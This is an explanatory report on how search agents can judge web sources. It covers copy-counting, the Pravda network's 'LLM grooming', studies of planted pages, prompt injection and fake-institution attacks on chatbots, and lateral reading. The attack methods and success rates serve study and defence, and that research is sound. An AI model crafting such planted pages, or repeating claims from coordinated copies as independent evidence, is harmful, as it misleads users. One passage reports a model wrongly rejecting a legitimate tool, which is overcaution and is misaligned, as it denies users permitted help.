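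Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web links so the models could replace broken ones. This cut the share of broken links to under 1%, although a smaller model kept generating links that the tool had already rejected. The tool checks only whether a link works, so it would accept a real page that has nothing to do with the claim.

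## Is a claim more likely to be true when several pages agree?

Agreement between pages is strong evidence for a claim when each author established it separately, but almost no evidence when the authors copied it from one another. In both cases, an agent sees a list of pages that agree. Copies are common on the web, and propagandists publish them by the million, so an agent should count how many separate origins a claim has rather than how many pages repeat it.

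### Three witnesses or one

A page that answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly is four times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false (80/20), so its likelihood ratio is 4. Three independent pages that agree have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Three copies of one page still have a ratio of only 4, because the second and third would have agreed with the first whether or not it was right. If the claim started with a 20% chance of being true, the independent pages raise that to 94%, while the copies raise it to 50%.

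Most groups of pages fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two pages, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The effective number of sources among *n* pages is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the smaller number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as the average of *n* equally correlated ones.

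| Correlation between errors | 3 pages | 10 pages | 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ten pages with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent sources, and adding more pages cannot raise this above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If each page has a likelihood ratio of 4, the ten together have a ratio of roughly 4^1.1, or 4.6. An agent that treated them as independent would calculate 4^10, which is over a million. Using the effective number of sources as an exponent is a rule of thumb, since the formula is exact for averages but not for likelihood ratios.

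The best-known argument for trusting a majority also assumes independence. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each page is right 60% of the time, a majority is right 65% of the time with three pages, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If 100 of the 101 pages copied the first, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

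Condorcet's result also works in reverse. When each page is more likely to be wrong than right, as may happen with a popular myth, reading more pages makes an agent surer of the wrong answer. If each page is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 independent pages is right about 2% of the time.

### Where the copies come from

Many newspapers print the same dispatch from a news agency such as Reuters, often under their own reporter's name. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) examined 2,207 British newspaper stories and found that about 60% came wholly or mainly from news agencies or public relations material.

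Errors in a press release spread in the same way. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared health stories in the British press with the university press releases they were based on. About a third of the releases exaggerated a causal claim. When a release did so, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. If nothing else links the stories' errors, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.37 between any two stories based on the same release, so however many newspapers run the story, they count as at most about 2.7 independent sources.

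A source that copied a claim from an encyclopedia can later appear to confirm it. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that British newspapers and a university press book had since used the name, and that Wikipedia cited one of the newspapers as the source for it.

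Once a language model has reworded them, ten such copies can look like the work of ten writers.

### Shared errors give copiers away

Two accurate sources will agree on most facts even if they were written independently. Independent sources are much less likely to contain the same mistake, because there are usually many ways to be wrong, so a shared mistake suggests copying. Mapmakers have long used this to catch plagiarists, by adding a street that doesn't exist and looking for it on rivals' maps.

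Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned the idea into an algorithm in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). In their opening example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Two of the sources copied a third, which was out of date, so a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

For each fact that two sources both state, the algorithm calculates how probable the observed match would be with and without copying. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, every fact has ten equally likely wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its values and finds the rest itself.

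| What the two sources state | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different values | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

If the initial chance of copying is 10%, one shared error raises it to 82%, while ten shared correct values raise it only to 41%. The algorithm doesn't know in advance which values are true, so it guesses them, estimates which sources copy, reduces the copiers' votes, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

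A shared error is much weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong. On a yes/no question with the same error rate, two pages are only about 4 times as likely to share a wrong answer if one copied the other than if they were written independently. Two pages that recommend ice for a burn may each have picked up the same folk remedy separately.

Software that detects copying by matching runs of words fails when a language model has changed the words. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues compares facts instead, so rewording alone doesn't defeat it, although another program must first extract the facts from the prose. It fails if the rewriting also changes the facts. For example, a language model that corrects a wrong date while rewording an article removes the shared error that was the best evidence of copying, and the facts the two versions still share are all true. The method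 also needs many facts per source, and a short news article may have only five, compared with thousands in a bookshop's catalogue.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign propaganda, traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones had about 955 visitors a month.

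The Pravda network only republishes material from state media, officials and pro-Russian influencers. *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that in countries such as Ukraine and Moldova the sources the network quoted most were all pro-Russian Telegram channels. Wikipedia articles also cite the network's pages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), so an article based on Wikipedia could repeat the network's claims without naming it.

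Researchers suspect that the intended readers are machines. They call the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a claim so that language models learn it in training or find it when they search. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) was the first attempt to measure the effect, and tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. NewsGuard phrased each claim three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

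One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social. Zelensky had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and one cited three articles from the same Pravda site as evidence.

The headline figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see these claims. A third of the prompts asked for misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it added a warning. The figure also doesn't isolate the network's influence, because the same claims appeared in the Russian media that the network copies. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 of the 151 that repeated a claim did not, partly because two of the chatbots don't cite sources.

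### Grooming or a shortage of other sources?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argued instead that chatbots cite Pravda mainly in data voids, where reliable pages are scarce and the search tool returns whatever exists. An invented concept is the extreme case, since only its inventor has written about it.

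On a single day in April 2025, the team put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda was cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of those used the link to support the false claim. Fourteen of the 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 were responses to prompts about obscure details found only in Pravda stories. No answer about the three claims that major media had widely debunked cited Pravda.

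The team's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, also lists no Pravda citations for the Truth Social question. NewsGuard's report had appeared about seven weeks earlier, and coverage of it may have filled that void, though the new prompt was also more neutral.

These results show where the Pravda network gets cited, but they are weaker evidence about manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of topics. But mass copying should have the most effect in data voids, where nobody else has written anything, so both explanations predict that citations will be concentrated there. The team acknowledged that a campaign could target data voids, but replied that Pravda translates everything in bulk and doesn't target them. Bulk translation would still fill many of them. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, likewise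 concluded that the two studies don't contradict each other.

Later tests mostly support the data-void account of when chatbots fail. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reported that 18% of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. When NPR tested chatbots on false foreign narratives, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. NPR also cited a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

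*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), deliberately tested claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that attributed or disputed it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. GDI tested no well-covered topics for comparison, so its figures show that data voids are risky but not how much riskier they are.

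Evidence on training data is still limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew future models but couldn't test it, because its test model's training data ended in December 2023. A model also doesn't necessarily learn every page in the archive. The one DFRLab tested could reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

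More than one network and more than one government have used this method. Euronews (2026) described a test by the British think tank Demos, based on 50 narratives from a fake Russian human rights group. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, says in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the operation's purpose, and that its material reached the answers through 437 different links. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that the test shows only that chatbots go along with leading questions, not that Russia tailored the sites to AI. That is a fair point about intent, but an agent that counted links would still have mistaken one source for hundreds. Israel funded a fake American think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*

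### Counting origins

Blocking known propaganda sites removes some copies of a claim, but an AI agent may still accept the claim. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. NewsGuard had predicted this problem because the network's claims also appear in the sources it copies.

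To trace a claim, the agent looks for whoever each page credits, opens that source, and repeats the step until it reaches someone who claims direct knowledge. Claude did part of this when GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It answered that every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it found no independent confirmation. In one of its eight answers, Mistral said yes without qualification.

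The agent has to open the credited source, because the credit may be false. In a response to NPR, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video that imitated the magazine.

Many pages don't credit a source. An agent can look for the origin of a claim by searching for an unusual number or misspelling from the page, comparing publication dates, and checking whether the sites share an owner. If it finds no origin, it is safer to assume the page is a copy, unless the page contains something a copier would not have had, such as its own interview, photograph or data. This assumption will undervalue some honest pages. A newspaper that reprints a news agency's report but also interviews a witness adds a second origin, but only for what the witness saw.

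Suppose an agent finds ten pages reporting that a village has fallen. Four carry the same agency dispatch, five are Pravda sites that copied it, and one is a blog that cites no source. The dispatch quotes Russia's defence ministry, so the agent has only one known origin for the claim. Ministries at war sometimes announce captures that haven't happened. If this one announces 90% of real captures and 45% of captures that never took place, an announcement is twice as likely when the village has fallen as when it hasn't. The announcement then raises the probability of a capture from 20% to 33%. A single statement from the Ukrainian army admitting the loss would be stronger evidence than all ten pages, because the army has good reason to deny it.

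## How often do planted pages get into agents' answers?

A planted page is one published to get search agents to retrieve it and repeat its claims. Researchers report success rates for such pages from 0% to over 90%. Much of this variation comes from how they tested the pages. Some published a page on the web and waited for an agent to find it, while others put the page directly into the agent's search results. Conventional spam seldom reaches the model, but on a subject nobody else has written about, a single planted page is often enough to get its claims into the answer.

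### From publication to answer

A planted page has to pass five steps. A search engine must index it, the agent's search tool must retrieve it, and the agent must select it from the results. The model must then believe the claim, meaning that it treats the claim as evidence, and repeat it to the user. The chance of passing all five is

P(success) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved) × P(selected) × P(believed) × P(repeated)

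where each probability assumes that the page has passed the earlier steps. Suppose the five are 80%, 10%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The page then succeeds about 1.9% of the time. A researcher who hands the same page to the model tests only the last two steps and gets 48%.

Three studies gave the planted page to the model: *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026; its test is called SearchGEO) and *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process from publication to answer by publishing pages on the live web. Chen, Hong and colleagues, who mapped the workflow of AI search products, started with spam that Google had already indexed.

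| Study | Steps tested | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hong and colleagues | Retrieved, selected | The answer links to the page | 0.22% |
| Liu and colleagues | All five | The answer links to a page / contains its invented details | 17.5% / 7.5% |
| Guerra and colleagues | All five | The answer uses, cites or lists the page | 31% |
| Dong and colleagues | Believed, repeated | The answer is unsafe in the intended way | 4.6% to 90.5% |
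| Chen, Ren and colleagues | Believed, repeated | The answer recommends the attacker's product | 0.0% to 31.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Believed, repeated | A flawed product enters the top three | 73% to 91% |

### Conventional spam rarely gets through

Chen, Hong and colleagues collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results through link farms, keyword stuffing and three other established methods. They sent the matching queries to nine AI search products, three times each. The products kept the spam out of their references in 99.78% of cases.

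For every 1,000 queries, the average product ran a search for 843. It retrieved the spam page for about 15 of those and cited it for about two.

This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, but in more than two thirds of those cases this was because it misclassified the query as a statement. On Google, 98% of the products' reworded queries no longer returned the spam page, which suggests that the spam depended on exact wording. An honest page from Google's top 50 might also drop out often, since AI products and Google share few sources. The model's reading of the pages matters mainly at the last stage, where the products dropped about 85% of the few spam pages they had retrieved. Most of the products ran on GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5, which date from 2024.

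Pages shaped for AI search did better. The team built 450 test pages in nine styles: a plain one, an old spam method, and seven designed around how AI search products work. The prompts confined each search to the team's own domain, so the test pages competed only with one another. The two most effective styles exploited how the products reword queries and favor text in short pieces. On one product, a single style supplied 65% of the test pages retrieved, while the plain style supplied none. These are shares of retrieved pages, so they don't show how often any style would succeed on the open web. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open the test pages.

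Most of the products also favoured highly ranked domains. ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. Chen, Hong and colleagues warn that trusting these domains too much invites attackers to abuse them, for example through redirects or comments on reputable sites.

### One bad page among the results

Poor pages appear in search results even when nobody is attacking. Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes/no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

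The main test used 300 cases, each with a harmless user question and one machine-written page added to the genuine search results. The cases covered advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions addressed to the model. The table shows how often the page had its intended effect on six of the 17 models. In the first setup, the software searched once and gave the model the results. In the second, the model could run up to three searches itself.

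| Model | One fixed search | Model runs its own searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% |

The model made the largest difference, but the software around it also mattered. In a third setup, a "deep research" program that splits up the question and searches in several rounds, the rate for GPT-4.1 mini fell to 57.4%. More searching lets an agent compare sources, but the researchers inserted the bad page only into the first set of results, so every further search diluted it. An attacker's page that ranked for several related queries would not be diluted in the same way.

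Misinformation was the hardest attack to resist. With the deep research program, it succeeded 57.1% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for prompt injection. A false claim can be harder to spot than an instruction addressed to the model, which is out of place on an ordinary web page.

These rates overstate the danger of a typical bad page, because Dong and colleagues tested the other models only on pages that had already misled Qwen3-8B. But they didn't ask for persuasive pages, and a determined attacker would try to write one.

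Failing to recognise bad pages was only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini caught 44% of them when it screened the search results as a separate task, which cut successful attacks by about half. Adding a warning to the answering model's prompt helped very little.

### Forged authority and staged agreement

SearchGEO shows which signals are worth forging. Chen, Ren and colleagues wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for the attacker to promote in each. They ran each request once with clean search results and six times with a different attack each time, giving 308 cases for each of 13 models. The success rates count only the 264 cases per model that included an attack.

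| Attack | Signal exploited | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | None | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | Apparent evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False summary in the search results | Relevance | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Page from a fake institution | Authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Different kinds of site that agree | Agreement | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Fake institution, with other pages that cite it | Authority and citations | 37.2% | 65.9% |

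The last two attacks replaced three of the ten results and the others only one, so they may have done better partly because they planted more pages. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the agreement attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Extra copies of the fake institution's page made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the false pages in the list.

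That result seems to conflict with the findings of Schuster and colleagues, whose models changed their answers when the same table appeared twice. Those models were smaller and had to choose between two versions of a fact, while Gemini was choosing what to recommend. In either case, ignoring exact copies would not be enough, because an attacker can make each page appear to come from a different publisher.

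Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall attack success rate, 31.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, with no successes in 264 attacks, although a true rate of about 1% could also produce that result. An overall rate understates the risk from an attacker who knows which method works. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall rate was 9.1%, but the attack with a fake institution and citations succeeded 31.8% of the time.

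The models that best resisted planted pages did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini, at 0.8%, searched little and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training.

That reliance may explain why GPT-5.4 mini did so badly on a newer subject, add-ons for AI agents. The researchers planted three sources that agreed on an add-on that didn't exist. Across three families of agent software, GPT-5.4 mini recommended the fake in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16. Claude never recommended it. But in a separate test with clean results, Claude rejected OpenClaw, a real agent program, or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases, an error that attack rates don't measure.

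OpenClaw's default settings also changed how the models responded to attacks. They lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall rate from 20.1% to 12.9% but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 31.4% to 34.1%. Gemini's rate for the fake institution alone rose by nearly 32 percentage points. The researchers did not identify which part of the software caused these changes. A model's safety result may therefore not hold when a developer runs it in different software.

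When the attack with a fake institution and citations didn't win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's product 15% of the time. A yes/no success rate counts these cases as failures.

### A seller hides one flaw

Wen and colleagues tested a more ordinary deception, in which a seller describes a real candidate product misleadingly. They wrote 600 shopping requests for items such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each request, they collected products and sources, then chose three products poorly matched to the user. They rewrote one ten-line source about one of these products at a time and left the other sources truthful. The model read about 3,900 words in all.

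In one example, the seller's page listed single sign-on, which lets staff use their work login, as part of a meeting tool's cheapest plan. According to the pricing page, that plan didn't include it. Other rewrites hid a drawback, presented the seller's text as an independent buyer's guide, or added references that did not support the claim.

| Model | Flawed product in top three, truthful page | Flawed product in top three, misleading page |
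|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% |

The figures for misleading pages are averages over eight realistic rewrites. The truthful page used the same template, so the difference isn't due to layout.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far worse in SafeGEO than in SearchGEO, where its overall rate was 20.1%. SafeGEO's task was easier for the attacker, who only had to get a product already on the shortlist into the top three. In SearchGEO, the attacker had to get the model to recommend a brand that might be unfamiliar.

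Gemma put the flawed product in its top three 58.6% of the time even when its answer recognised the flaw, compared with 92.8% when its answer missed it.

Asking for reasons and citations lowered Gemma's rate to 64.6% but raised Qwen's to 85.8%, since a model can cite a misleading page as easily as an accurate one. Making the model list the evidence for and against each claim before ranking the products worked best, but the flawed product still reached the top three 39% of the time with Qwen and 73% with Devstral.

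### Planting pages on the live web

On the live web, the agent also has to find the planted page. Liu and colleagues first recorded which sites ten Chinese and Western AI search products cited most. Many of these sites let anyone post. In April 2026 the team published 27 articles across nine such sites, about an invented concept, an invented product and an already widely discussed matter of opinion. Each article contained made-up names or figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

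Eight of the ten products cited the invented concept within seven days. Only three cited the articles on the invented product, and three cited those on the matter of opinion. But when the team tried ten more invented subjects, including places, foods and entertainment, nine of them got into at least one product's answers.

Agents sometimes cited the planted articles without repeating their false content. After Perplexity first cited the invented concept, it linked to the team's articles in 37% of its answers on the subject, but none of those answers contained the made-up details. The corresponding figures for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, were 86% and 66%.

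The planted pages exploited the domain as a signal. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site showed up before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear in a response, and a self-hosted blog did not appear even with 40. In effect, an article on a frequently cited site had a high source prior, even if a new account posted it.

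The researchers paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research method. The service had 13 posts online within half an hour, and Doubao cited one of them, including its made-up details, within another hour. The team made only one purchase and checked only one success, so the test doesn't show how often such promotion works. Deleting a false page may not stop an agent from citing it immediately. Doubao was still citing the team's articles four days after the team deleted them.

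Guerra and colleagues used only one planted page per subject. They invented 56 claims on subjects with little or no reliable coverage and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each in three tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 responses.

That average depends heavily on where the researchers put the pages. Pages on an established domain appeared in 56% of responses, and pages on new sites that Google had indexed appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to discover never appeared. This last group made up 15 of the 56 subjects, so a different mix would have changed the average.

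The wording of the page mattered much less. Features thought to attract AI citations, such as statistics and references, had no detectable effect, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one. This does not necessarily contradict the results for the 450 test pages, which competed with one another to answer the same question. A page that is alone on its subject has little to gain from better presentation.

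An agent can reasonably cite the only page on a subject if it tells the user how thin the evidence is. But of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 73% gave no warning. ChatGPT added a warning to 54% of such answers when the user sounded doubtful, compared with 21% when the user sounded neutral.

### Hot dogs, an eye disease and airline phone numbers

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing a false article for his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, put Germain first, and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. The article exploited relevance, because it answered the question exactly and nobody else had written about the subject. The same method would work for a clinic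 or an investment firm that wanted to top a list nobody else had compiled.

An earlier case exploited the format of a scientific paper. The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented an eye disease and described it in two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. ThePrint reported that the named author and university were fictitious, and that one paper admitted that "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease as real and Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000. Those chatbots are long out of date, but some scientists made the same mistake and cited the preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

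In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that scammers had planted fake customer-service numbers on hacked government and university websites, and on YouTube and Yelp, where anyone can post. When Aurascape's researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations line, it gave them a scammer's number. The scammers exploited the host sites' reputations, and posting in several places made it look as if independent sources agreed. They only needed the answer to include their phone number, because they could carry out the scam once the customer called.

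## What works better than surface signals?

The better methods use evidence from outside the page, such as what others have written about its publisher or how often the site's other claims are true. Professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar sites well this way, and they are faster than people who study the page itself. Language models can do parts of this, but less well. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on sources that don't coordinate to deceive. Most of the methods work worst for new and small sources, because little evidence about such sources exists.

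### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means judging a site by leaving it and finding out what others say about it. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants judged live websites, could search anywhere, and said aloud what they were thinking.

In the first task, fact-checkers, historians and students judged two articles on school bullying, with up to five minutes for each site. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't clearly choose between the two sites,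 and 60% of the students chose the College's.

The second task used minimumwage.com, which argues against raising wages. The site lists a research institute as its parent organization, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
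| Score for judging the wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The times leave out two historians and nine students who never left the College's first page. The last row includes people who found the firm only after a hint that someone else was paying for the site.

One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for its name and opened the Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper coverage. He reached an accurate verdict in under two minutes. Seven of the ten historians stayed on the page long enough to comment on its list of references, which many of them took as a sign of reliability. Students praised the layout and lack of advertisements. One guessed from the .org address that a government agency might have subsidised the site.

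Another fact-checker evaluating the wage site learned from SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying, that the institute was a front. She then opened the radio story that SourceWatch cited to check that it supported the claim.

In a third task, participants had to find out who paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), the fact-checkers again did best. They looked through the search results before opening any, while some historians and students clicked indiscriminately on links near the top.

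The study was small, and eight of the fact-checkers worked in New York or Washington, so some may already have known of these groups. The scores also measured whether people identified an organisation and its aims, which is different from checking its claims, because a lobbying group can publish correct figures.

### Teaching the method

People can learn lateral reading in a few lessons, though not everyone does. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who took such lessons in a civics course with 94 who took the ordinary course. The same four instructors taught both groups.

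Students spent three classes learning four steps: look for trusted coverage of the claim, find the original version, investigate the source, and start again if the search finds nothing useful. They then had three classes of practice and three online assignments. In a test about two weeks later, they were more likely than the other group to read laterally and to judge trustworthiness correctly. Two weeks is too short to show whether the skill lasts. Students who attempted more of the assignments were more likely to improve, but they may already have been more motivated.

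An operator could put the same four steps into a system prompt. The agent would still have to find facts about a publisher and recognise which ones matter.

### Background checks written by models

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) tested whether models can write media background checks, which are short descriptions of a publisher's owners, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, and had models write their own for comparison. In the version with search, a program sent Google seven standard queries about each publisher and extracted short answers from the results. The model then added the answers to its draft one at a time.

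GPT-3.5 Turbo's checks contained 22.7% of the facts in the human-written checks when it worked without search, and 26.1% when it used search. The scoring was imperfect, since the human checks scored only 84% when compared with themselves. Schlichtkrull examined ten of the model's checks by hand and found that they most often omitted names, such as the editor's, which may matter little. But they also left out three failed fact-checks.

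Even incomplete background checks on sources changed a model's answers. Eleven researchers compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single source, with and without a background check on that source. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. On a five-point scale of how misled they would feel, they gave answers with the check 1.57 and answers without it 2.58. These are opinions, so they don't show how many more of the answers were correct.

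Newer models did little better at writing the checks. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on 200 outlets, and each included less than 30% of the reference facts. Giving GPT-5 mini a collection of documents about the outlets raised its share from 24.8% to 27.8%, and several other models hardly improved. GPT-5 mini made fewer errors than the others. It is no longer a current model, and an agent that chose its own queries might find more.

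Both studies removed Media Bias/Fact Check from the search results so that the models couldn't copy it. A working agent could read the site, so these figures understate what it could learn about an outlet that someone has already reviewed.

This doesn't help with outlets that nobody has reviewed. When Nichols and colleagues graded a sample of the checks by hand, 71% of those on local news outlets scored 1 or less out of 3 for informativeness. One model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a Tennessee newspaper, failing a fact-check, but that would also be true of a newly invented newspaper.

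### What lateral reading assumes

Lateral reading works only if the search results about a source come from people independent of it. One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study searched for the name of the wage site and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative" to the query didn't help, so she returned to the original page.

The outside sources may be unreliable too. Schlichtkrull points out that checking them takes another round of searching, which turns up more sources to check, and so on without end. An agent has to stop at sources it already has good reason to trust.

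A forger who wants to defeat lateral reading must fake a reputation on other sites, for example with reviews or an encyclopedia entry. This takes more work than typing an author biography, but it can be done. In the SearchGEO tests, the most successful attack on average was a fake institution with other pages that cited it. Tracing a favourable mention back to its evidence, as the fact-checker did with the radio story, makes such an attack harder.

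The method also takes time. At seven queries per publisher, checking ten unfamiliar sites would take 70 extra searches, although an operator could store the results and reuse them until they went out of date.

A new site may have no reputation to look up. Novaknown reports that a partisan site called *The Alaska Independent* registered its web address on May 30, 2026, and that a local newspaper identified the organisation behind it on August 7. In the ten weeks between, an agent might have found nothing about the site. An agent that rejected every site without a reputation would have avoided this one, but it would also have rejected every reliable new site.

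### Scoring a site by its facts

Track-record scoring judges a site by how often its checkable statements are true, regardless of its reputation. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google scored 5.6 million websites this way in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015).

Sixteen programs extracted facts from web pages in the form (subject, attribute, value), such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A site's accuracy is the probability that a value it gives is correct, so leaving out a subject doesn't lower it. The method starts by assuming that every site is 80% accurate, or by estimating each site's accuracy from a comparison of its facts with Freebase, a large public database. It then estimates which values are true, giving more weight to the more accurate sites, and uses those estimates to update each site's accuracy. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

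The extraction programs make many more mistakes than the websites do, so the method has to separate the two kinds of error. In the team's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs read the eight pages and produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". Counting each reading as a vote would produce a tie. But three of the programs mostly agree, so the method infers that the other two often misread pages. It estimates how often each program finds a fact that is on the page and how often each reports one that isn't.

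A site's accuracy is then

accuracy = Σ (chance the site states the fact × chance the fact is true) / Σ (chance the site states the fact)

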